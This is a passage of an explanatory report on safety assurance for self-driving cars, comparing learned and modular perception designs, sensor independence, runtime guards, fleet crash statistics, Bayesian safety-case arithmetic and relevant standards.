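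Engineers could test whether the camera and radar software fail independently, but that would take as much data as testing the combined system directly. To show that the radar software misses at most one in 1,000 of the people the camera software missed, they need about 3,000 camera misses without a single radar miss. If the camera software misses one in 1,000 pedestrians, collecting those misses takes three million pedestrians. The independence argument therefore reduces the data needed only where engineers have another reason to expect independence, such as sensors that work on different physical principles. It also supports adding an independent guard to an end-to-end system as much as it supports dividing perception into modules.

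Later theory has not settled the question of training data. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies programs that repeatedly apply one learned rule to their own previous output. The number of training examples needed does not grow with the number of steps if the examples show every intermediate step, but it can grow in proportion to the number of steps if they show only the final answer. This favours training on labelled intermediate results such as objects and paths.

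But *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs an opposite case, where all the candidate rules give the same final answer after two steps. A learner then needs no examples to get the answer right, though it would need many to learn the rule. Similarly, if a car should brake for an object whether it is a cyclist or a pedestrian, a system trained only on braking never has to learn the difference. Neither result concerns driving, and real networks may behave like either case.

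### Do more data and larger models remove the errors?

Developers who have built both kinds of system say that large learned models have worked better than hand-designed ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's early software as many specialised modules that became impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo now prefers a few large models and wants the data to determine what is relevant, "rather than brittle human priors". Hwang and colleagues also found that EMMA planned better when trained on more of Waymo's internal data. Earlier evidence from photographs supports this, since the most accurate model on altered images was a very large discriminative network.

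A company's account of its own progress is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Waymo's cars also use three kinds of sensor, detailed maps and a separate check on each planned path, so the company's safety record can't show how much the larger models contributed.

More data also helps less as situations become rarer. If a situation occurs once every ten million miles, a fleet that has driven 200 million miles will have met it about 20 times, but the fleet will probably never have met one that occurs once every billion miles. Waymo fills some of this gap with simulation in which other road users react to the car, though a simulator can produce only what its own model allows.

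The largest models don't run in the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour. The students retain much of the teachers' performance but may differ from them in rare cases, so test results from a teacher are not enough to establish how the car will behave.

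### What designers leave out

Uber's engineers gave their software no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block. Supporters of learned systems see this as typical of explicit models, which contain only what somebody thought to include. One supporter, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argues in a post reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* that human values are very hard to codify and easier to learn from data, and that the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined.

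Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes around it may be clear, so a model that contains only objects and drivable space would allow the car to drive past. Waymo uses a language model with wide general knowledge, which can recognise the fire without an engineer having added "burning vehicle" to a list, and can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

However, a learned system also has omissions, and nobody has a list of them. If the training data rarely shows people pushing bicycles across a road, the network may handle them badly, and nobody will find the problem by looking for a missing line of code. Bloomfield and Rushby make a related criticism of language models. They accept that a language model may have learned an implicit world model from its training data, but they consider implicit models unpredictable and expect their flaws to be irregular.

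An explicit model, such as an occupancy grid, also doesn't have to name everything it contains. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a primary system that identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A second, simpler system might register only an unclassified obstruction and move the car to another lane in time. In Tempe, the damaging omission was in the rules for how unclassified objects move. The rule "it may move in any direction at up to running speed" would have been safe without any more knowledge of bicycles. Such a rule makes the car cautious around every unidentified object, so the car also slows down when it doesn't need to.

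### Networks that learn to predict the next images

Machine-learning researchers also use the term "world model" for a network that learns to generate future sensor data from past data, often for a given steering or braking action. To predict the next second of video well, it has to capture how cars turn and that a pedestrian hidden behind a van still exists. It can learn this from unlabeled recordings, because the next frame provides the right answer.

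In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) used such a network as a simulator. They trained a driving program in the scenes it generated, then ran the program in a real driver-assistance system. Waymo (2026) has introduced a generative model that produces camera and lidar data for its simulations. Tesla has a network that generates all eight of its cars' camera views at once, according to a social media summary by Sawyer Merritt, a commentator on the company.

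In principle, a car could run a network like this while driving and compare each prediction with the sensor data. It would then have a surprise signal without a hand-built model, much as Cao and Bansal's simulated car did.

Raw prediction error may not measure what a safety engineer needs, though. Suppose the network predicts the probability that each pixel will be bright. A tree's moving leaves cover 10,000 pixels, each as likely to be bright as dark. The best prediction is 0.5, so each pixel has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, and the tree contributes 2,500 to the total. A pedestrian then appears and brightens 1,000 pixels that the network had given a 0.01 probability of being bright. Each has a squared error of 0.98, for a total of only 980, so the leaves count as more surprising than the pedestrian.

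The software can correct for this by dividing each error by the variance implied by the network's predicted probability, as in the surprise test for a Kalman filter. For the leaves, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the result is 1, which is normal. For the pedestrian, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the result is 99. A learned model can therefore provide a useful signal if its probabilities are right. But networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar input, where the signal matters most.

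Even a well-calibrated value of 99 means only that something improbable happened in that part of the image. The cause could be a pedestrian or a plastic bag, and the value doesn't give its distance or speed. The training data is also biased, because recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes. A network trained on them may predict that a dangerous manoeuvre will end safely, and the error will appear only when it is too late to brake.

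A learned network that predicted objects instead of pixels would avoid some of these problems. The software could measure, in metres, how far the network's predictions were from the next detections. Jha and colleagues propose the same loop with a hand-built model, but their argument also allows a learned one.

### What the developers say they run

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) places the main dispute between Waymo and companies such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which are developing networks to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Thirumalai, speaking for Waymo, told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation.

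In Waymo's design, a sensor-fusion network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces both learned features and an explicit list of objects. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) also shows both outputs. A language model trained with Gemini interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. A third network uses these results to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. During training, errors can flow back through the whole system, so Waymo uses end-to-end training even though it rejects a purely end-to-end system. A separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

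Some of Waymo's design resembles top-down perception. Waymo calls its detailed maps a "prior" and treats them as another input, like a memory. Since the map already contains the permanent layout of the road, the computer can spend its time on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Jha and colleagues give a similar reason for sending the known lanes to the lane finder. Both designs also divide the software into a fast part and a slow part. In the design by Jha and colleagues, a persistent prediction error triggers the slow part, whereas Waymo describes the language model as an additional source of information for the network that plans the path.

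Tesla takes a different position on almost every point. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), which summarises Elluswamy's public statements, describes the company's system as a single end-to-end network that uses only cameras, without radar, lidar or detailed maps. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy contrasts this with the modular, sensor-heavy systems of most competitors. The network can also output readable predictions and answer questions about its decisions. According to Merritt's summary, these outputs help engineers find faults and ensure safety, but they do not drive the car.

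Wayve, a British company, also favours a single network. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview summary from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Wayve's chief executive Alex Kendall says he founded the company because he believed one large network would outperform modular, hand-coded software. He stresses that the system can adapt to new vehicles and cities within weeks.

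These accounts come from companies selling their designs, and the Tesla and Wayve ones are second-hand. They still show that the choice is largely no longer between hand-coded modules and one network, because even Waymo relies on a few large learned models. The companies still disagree about how much explicit structure to keep, and whether the car should use it while driving or only engineers should use it afterwards.

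### A requirement needs a model in the same terms

Software can check the rule "keep at least one metre from any pedestrian" only if something in the system represents pedestrians and their positions. A network that outputs only steering commands doesn't provide this information. Engineers could count how often the car comes too close to people in tests, but they couldn't check a particular plan before the car carries it out.

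Readable outputs only partly solve this. EMMA can write "pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]" before it plans a path, and a guard might be able to use that output. But Hwang and colleagues warn that the model's object list, explanation and driving decision may not always agree, though they usually do. They also found that plan quality was about the same whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the path. An explanation written after the path can't have influenced it. A correct list of pedestrians therefore doesn't prove that the plan takes them into account.

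A guard avoids this problem if it checks whether the path itself passes too close to a listed pedestrian, regardless of why the network chose that path. Waymo gives this kind of check as a main reason for keeping explicit objects and road layout alongside its learned features. The check needs no prediction loop, and it is a strong answer to the objection that requirements cannot be stated for learned systems.

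The guard still depends on the list. Waymo describes its validation layer as independent, but doesn't explain in either post whether the layer has its own perception or uses objects from the same sensor-fusion network. If it uses those objects, it can't catch any that the network missed. The layer is also partly learned, unlike the simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby would trust most.

Comparing forecasts with later detections could catch some of those misses. Waymo's system already forecasts where other road users will go and detects where they are in the next frame. With very little extra computation, software could report when a pedestrian in the forecast is missing from the new detections. Waymo does not mention such a check. The check could warn the planner about a person who was detected a tenth of a second earlier, but it would not help with someone the network had never detected.

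## What would each design allow a safety case to claim?

Comparing Waymo's forecasts with its later detections would probably make its cars safer, but a safety case needs a figure for how safe a car is and good reasons to believe it. On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, weak assurance supports a claim of about one failure in a thousand, modest assurance one in a million, and strong assurance one in a billion. They place self-driving cars with airliners at the strong end. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept driverless cars that were only somewhat better. About 3,200 people die on German roads each year, and they cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

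### Two outlooks on learned software

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two outlooks on justifying such figures for systems that contain neural networks. The dependability outlook comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers are expected to understand almost completely how each critical part works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, because its weights come from training rather than from a design that an engineer can inspect. The safety case therefore gives the network little or no credit and relies on simpler components that can override it.

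In the trustworthiness outlook, engineers gather evidence about the network itself, such as the quality of its training data and how often it makes mistakes, and credit the network for good results in the safety case. Many safety cases will fall between the two outlooks. Engineers faced a similar choice when they first used off-the-shelf software of uncertain quality in critical systems.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes possible evidence about a network. A requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. Engineers have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden she can be, and how many frames in a row the network may miss her before the car does something dangerous. They can then measure how often the network fails. Burton doesn't think this is enough, because failures cluster around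 certain inputs and nobody knows exactly how common those inputs are on the road. The safety case also needs evidence about the network's specific weaknesses and about the software that catches its errors while the car is driving.

Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this kind of work but say that it makes networks more reliable without putting a justified limit on how often they fail. The dependability outlook has its own difficulty because a guard also needs information about what is on the road.

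### Why guards need an accurate world model

Ordinary software can check whether a planned path is safe, because stopping distances and the motion of vehicles follow well-understood physics, but it needs a description of the surroundings to check the path against. For some machines this description is simple. A drone that must stay inside a block of airspace needs only its own position, which a conventional navigation system can supply, so engineers can assure the whole guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could likewise run on its own isolated track. A car on a city street also needs the positions of all the other road users.

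Jha and colleagues explain that giving the guard separate perception doesn't remove the problem. If the guard builds its world model with conventional software, the model will be less accurate than the main system's and the guard will raise false alarms. If conventional software could build a model good enough to avoid them, the main system could use it too. And if the guard uses a neural network, engineers again have to assure a neural network, probably one that has had less development and testing than the main system's.

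Developers therefore have to choose between a crude guard they can assure and a capable one they can't. The usual crude guard is automatic emergency braking, which new cars in the United States must have by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby report tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side collisions at intersections. A government study sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and braking for an obstacle ahead can prevent only some of these.

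One improvement would be a set of simple guards, each for a very narrow ODD, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. A separate component would recognise the current conditions and choose the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this component would probably need machine learning, but for a much easier task than finding pedestrians.

Another option is to put a more capable system between the main system and the emergency guard. In nuclear power stations, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it if the plant strays from safe conditions, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. Shutdowns are expensive, so the limitation system is useful even though the final safety claim doesn't rely on it. The table compares several arrangements that Bloomfield and Rushby consider for a car.

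| Arrangement | What engineers could assure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning, no guard | Nothing, from the dependability outlook | Everything depends on the networks |
| Adding an emergency guard with its own simple sensing | Protection in the emergencies it covers | Late, harsh and limited |
| Adding only a guard that checks plans in the shared world model | That plans are safe if the model is right | Misses whatever the model omits |
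| The same plan guard, with several different perception systems building one model | The model and the car, but only weakly | The perception systems may fail together |
| All of these together | Protection in covered emergencies, and weakly that they will be rare | The layers can interfere with one another |

Such a car's crash rate depends on how often the main system creates an emergency and how often the guard fails to deal with it. Suppose the main system creates one emergency every 10,000 hours, and the guard fails in one emergency in 10,000. The car then crashes once every 100 million hours. But if the guard doesn't cover one emergency in ten, perhaps because another car is coming from the side, the car crashes about once every 100,000 hours, however reliable the guard is in the other nine. Better perception therefore still matters a great deal, even with an excellent emergency guard.

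Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, take a position between the two outlooks. They want learned perception to build an explicit world model that ordinary software can query and check, with a monitor that can hand control to a simpler, verified controller. They also want the perception software to report when it can't identify something. They warn against assuming the world model is always correct, since it will contain perception errors.

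### The top-down argument as a tree

Jha and colleagues want to assure the world model itself, so that a guard can rely on it. Their outline of the argument can be set out as a tree in which each claim rests on the ones below it:

- Any action that is safe according to the world model is also safe in the real world.
  - When prediction errors are small, the model is safely approximate.
    - The system has no systemic faults, since a few million simulated miles would have exposed them. (Unproved)
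    - The software reports a large error whenever the model is dangerously wrong. (Unproved)
  - When a prediction error is large, the response keeps the model safely approximate.
    - If hardware has failed, the fault-tolerant computer handles it. (Assumed, though engineers have established methods for this)
    - If a sensor briefly misreads the scene, the software can extrapolate for a few frames, because the world will not change much in that time. (Unproved)
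    - Where other sensors are available, the software can rely on them, because they fail independently. (Unproved)
    - If the surprise is real, the slower level of reasoning repairs the model, rebuilds it or moves the car. (Unproved, and the details depend on the system)
    - Anything else this slower level adds makes the model more cautious. (True of the ghosts, but it doesn't ensure that the car has a safe action left)

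Jha and colleagues think this structure could support a deductive argument, in which the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. That would be an advantage over the usual safety case for a bottom-up pipeline, because a reviewer could see exactly which premises to test. But if the argument needed all five of the premises marked "unproved", and each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 77%.

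Simulation can support the premise about systemic faults when the faults involve common things, such as red cars. Three million simulated miles without such a fault would show, with 95% confidence, that these faults occur less than about once per million miles. But an object that appears once in ten million miles has only a 26% chance of appearing in three million.

Jha and colleagues do not expect simulation to find exceptionally rare failures, so the surprise check has to catch those on the road. It can do so if the failure is brief or affects only one sensor. Neither branch of the argument covers a rare kind of object that every detector consistently misses, because the simulation will probably not include it and the prediction errors will stay small.

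The premise about reporting dangerous errors is easier to test. Jha and colleagues suggest corrupting the sensor interpretations in simulation and checking that the software raises a surprise. For example, testers could delete a pedestrian from the detector's output in 3,000 varied scenes. If the software flagged every deletion, they could claim with 95% confidence that it flags at least 99.9% of such deletions. This claim is useful, and a conventional pipeline can't support it unless the pipeline also compares its forecasts with its detections. The claim applies only to pedestrians who were already in the model.

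By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby claimed less for the design. They think its structure could justify modest confidence, but not enough to assure the safety of the whole car. They use it instead to support the claim that the emergency guard will rarely have to act. Developers could test that claim directly, though a bottom-up car could pass the same test. To show with 95% confidence that the guard acts less than once in 10,000 hours, they would need about 30,000 hours in which it never acts, or less than two weeks of continuous driving by 100 cars.

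### The 2021 safety case templates

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used the same idea in safety case templates that the consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory. Each template connects claims to evidence and lists "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be wrong. The main template combines a learned sensor with conventional guards that check the surroundings, the network's internal state and its output. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest predictive processing for systems where no single sensor performs well enough, even with its guards.

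They give the example of five independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time. At least three of the five will be right 99.1% of the time, so the combined model deserves more confidence than any one sensor. That gain comes entirely from voting, which a bottom-up fusion engine could do without predicting anything. The example therefore supports using several sensors, but not top-down perception in particular. An error rate of nearly one in a hundred is also far too high for even modest assurance.

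The templates are stricter about independence than the 2020 argument, which assumes that different kinds of sensor fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues require evidence of independence, or at least a limit on how strongly the failures are related. They also contrast two causes of failure that sensors can share. Rain makes all the sensors less accurate, but probably in inconsistent ways, so the errors are likely to show up. But if an object wasn't in the training data, every sensor may miss it in every frame.

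The templates also cover systems that keep several candidate models, such as one with a bicycle and one with a pedestrian. The safety case should justify enough confidence that the true situation is among the candidates, and show that the planned action is acceptably safe in all of them.

One of Bloomfield and colleagues' sample claims is that the model correctly identifies and locates 99.5% of the objects "it has been trained to track". The quoted phrase excludes exactly the objects that a systemic fault would hide. They call their sample claims rather speculative, and include them partly to show how far the usual test scores are from the figures a safety case needs.

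### What shared failures do to the numbers

Suppose a car has two perception channels, and each fails on one in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when the car needs the right answer. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on one demand in 100 million. If the second channel fails in 1% of the cases where the first does, both fail on one demand in a million, 100 times as often. If it fails in 10% of those cases, both fail on one demand in 100,000.

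Fog can produce the 1% figure even if neither channel affects the other. Suppose 1% of demands occur in fog, and each channel works perfectly in clear air but fails once in 100 demands in fog. Each channel still fails once in 10,000 demands overall. Both fail together once in 10,000 demands in fog (100 × 100), which is once in a million demands overall, because only one demand in 100 occurs in fog. Using radar for one channel would help, because fog affects radar much less than cameras or lidar. Developers could also exclude fog from the ODD, but the car would then have to recognise fog reliably.

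Shared training data can be worse, because the failures may coincide every time. If one demand in 100,000 involves something absent from the training data, and both networks miss it, the combined failure rate is at least one in 100,000, however accurate the networks are on everything else.

Shared labels can lead a camera network and a lidar network to make the same mistakes, even though they use different physical signals. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers often use another AI system to label training data because there is too much for people to label. If that system overlooks people carrying large umbrellas, both networks may learn to treat them as background. Testers who score the networks against the same labels will then count these misses as correct, so the tests will not reveal the fault.

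Some situations are also hard to interpret. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged her several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this. They say that proving two channels fail independently is infeasible, although engineers can gain modest confidence in their independence and look for evidence against it. Showing with 95% confidence that the channels' failures overlap by no more than about 1% would take three million demands, because testers would first have to collect 300 failures of one channel.

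A top-down design needs its sensor channels to fail independently as much as a bottom-up one does, but its feedback can make their failures less independent. If the world model sends the same wrong prediction to the camera and lidar software, it can bias both in the same direction. At the roadworks, both might search for lane markings beside the old line and report that the old lane is still there. Designers could avoid this by running one channel without predictions, or by using predictions only to check that channel's results afterwards. A safety case would have to explain which they had done.

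### Counting miles instead

A safety case can also rely on how far a fleet has driven, regardless of the cars' architecture. If fatal crashes happen at random, once every T miles on average, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−n/T), which is about 5% when n is three times T. So if the target is at most one fatal crash every T miles, a fleet that drives 3T miles without one has shown with 95% confidence that it meets the target.

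In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. From this rate, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Showing that it was 100 times better would take 27.5 billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about airliners. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, testing alone would take about a billion hours without failure, or roughly 115,000 years, just to show that another billion hours without failure are as likely as not.

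When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the 275 million driverless miles required by their RAND test were a very distant prospect. Waymo now reports about 271 million through June 2026, across five metropolitan areas. Reaching 275 million would not be enough to pass, because the test requires those miles to be free of deaths, and Waymo's headline safety figure combines deaths with serious injuries. The test's benchmark, the national death rate, also covers rural roads and long highway journeys, where the risks are different. Passing would show only that the cars were no worse than the average driver.

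### What the fleet records show

The results for less rare crashes are very good. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That is a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%, if the human benchmark is right. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated.

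The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary crashes after studying about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

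A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the study and reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports a 92% reduction in crashes with pedestrians.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to these comparisons because they compare new cars with expensive sensors to an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so they may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study partly answers this objection by comparing claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims for the latest generation of human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90%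 fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

However, deaths are too rare for a safety case to claim much about them from this record. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor collisions are much more common, so a company needs fewer miles to compare their frequency, and that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences. Using these results to predict deaths assumes that whatever makes minor crashes rarer also makes fatal ones rarer. But a car that avoids nearly every ordinary crash could still fail badly in a situation its developers never considered.

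The software has also changed over those 271 million miles. Strictly, the calculation applies to one version driving in unchanging conditions, so every update that might affect safety restarts the count. Developers can argue that a new version is at least as safe as the last, but they need evidence about the change, since a retrained network can lose an ability the old one had.

New places raise the same problem. Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Even among those cities, the IIHS results varied widely, according to ConsumerAffairs. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often in Phoenix and 71% less often in Los Angeles, but only 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin they crashed 4% more often, although the sample was small.

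*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a safety case can count evidence from driving in a different area. In its example, 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old area count as about 120 in the new one. The example is fairly favourable because it assumes difficult scenarios are less common in the new area (9%, compared with 14% in the old one).

One company also can't rely on another's record. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco and reported 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo, close to the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 after it began commercial service. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes the mileage that the IIHS needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS president David Harkey said the present reporting system isn't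 good enough to monitor a large expansion.

The records show that a largely learned system can do very well on the roads where it operates. But they measure the performance of whole cars, so they cannot show whether stronger top-down feedback would have made the cars safer or less safe.

### Combining an argument with miles

Conservative Bayesian inference lets a safety case combine evidence from miles driven with what engineers know about the design. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and engineers can rarely justify one. They may only be able to say, for example, that they are 80% confident the rate is below some figure. Many priors fit that statement, and the conservative method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019)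 applied this method to self-driving cars.

Suppose the target is at most one death per 100 million miles, and engineers are 80% confident that their car achieves one per billion. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at exactly one per billion and the other 20% just above one per 100 million, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the target are:

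(0.8 / 0.2) × e^(0.9 × n / 100 million)

For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which takes 173 million miles. The table gives the distance for other levels of prior confidence.

| Prior confidence in one death per billion miles or better | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571 million |
| 50% | 327 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 90% | 83 million |

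The simple calculation of three times the target gives 300 million miles. The conservative Bayesian method requires more when the prior confidence is 50%, because it defines confidence differently. In the simple calculation, 95% confidence means that a car worse than the target would pass the test at most 5% of the time. In the Bayesian method, it means a 95% probability that this particular car meets the target, so a car that engineers initially doubted needs more evidence.

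The table also shows that if a good structural argument raised prior confidence from 50% to 80%, the fleet would need about 154 million fewer miles. The top-down design would have an advantage if its argument deserved more confidence than the best argument for a bottom-up pipeline. Jha and colleagues give no figure for this and list measuring it as future work. Several of their premises would have to be tested before 80% was reasonable.

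Failures make the calculation harder. Earlier versions of the method covered systems such as nuclear shutdown software, where engineers expect no failures during testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to road tests in which failures do occur. In the example with 80% prior confidence, if the good car's rate is exactly one death per billion miles, one death in testing would raise the required distance from 173 million to 429 million miles.

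Bloomfield and Rushby give a more optimistic example. If engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 10n hours without failing is about 96%, even under the least favourable assumptions. But nearly all of that 96% comes from the engineers' prior confidence, because a system without faults never fails. Such confidence may be reasonable for a small, carefully verified program, such as the software in an emergency guard, but not for an object detector, which is known to miss people sometimes.

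Where such a prior is justified, it also allows what Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A manufacturer with few cars might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of driving in the first year. By their rule, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, and the first year's driving would then support a larger fleet in the second. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that early users bear more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider it ethical if the initial risk is already tolerable. The method also requires the future to resemble the past, so the safety case has to account for each software update and each new city.

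### What the standards require

Standards for automated vehicles mostly specify what developers must demonstrate and leave the design to them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun. Burton explains that the standard requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal, along with validation targets that show whether the system meets it. Developers can divide these targets among the parts of the car, so perception may have its own limit on missed pedestrians.

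ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. It covers their safety requirements, training and test data, safety analysis, monitoring after release and the assurance argument. It is closer to the trustworthiness outlook because much of the evidence concerns the learned component itself, but a developer can also include guards and other protection around it.

UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as an outcome-based standard, which sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. None of the three standards requires the world model to send predictions back to the sensors or their software. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, comes closer to prescribing an architecture. It endorses conventional software that monitors complex functions and overrides them when necessary, but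 this software constrains the aircraft's behaviour rather than its method of perception.

Feedback could still help developers meet these standards. UL 4600 has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that indicate when a claim in the safety case may be false. For example, if the case assumes that the car stays at least one metre from pedestrians, the developer should record how often it comes closer. The rate of large prediction errors could be another indicator. A rise after a software update, or in one district of a new city, would give the developer a reason to investigate before anyone was hurt. A fleet would record these errors far more often than crashes. However, a low rate would be reassuring only if the developer had separate evidence that the detectors were not consistently missing something.
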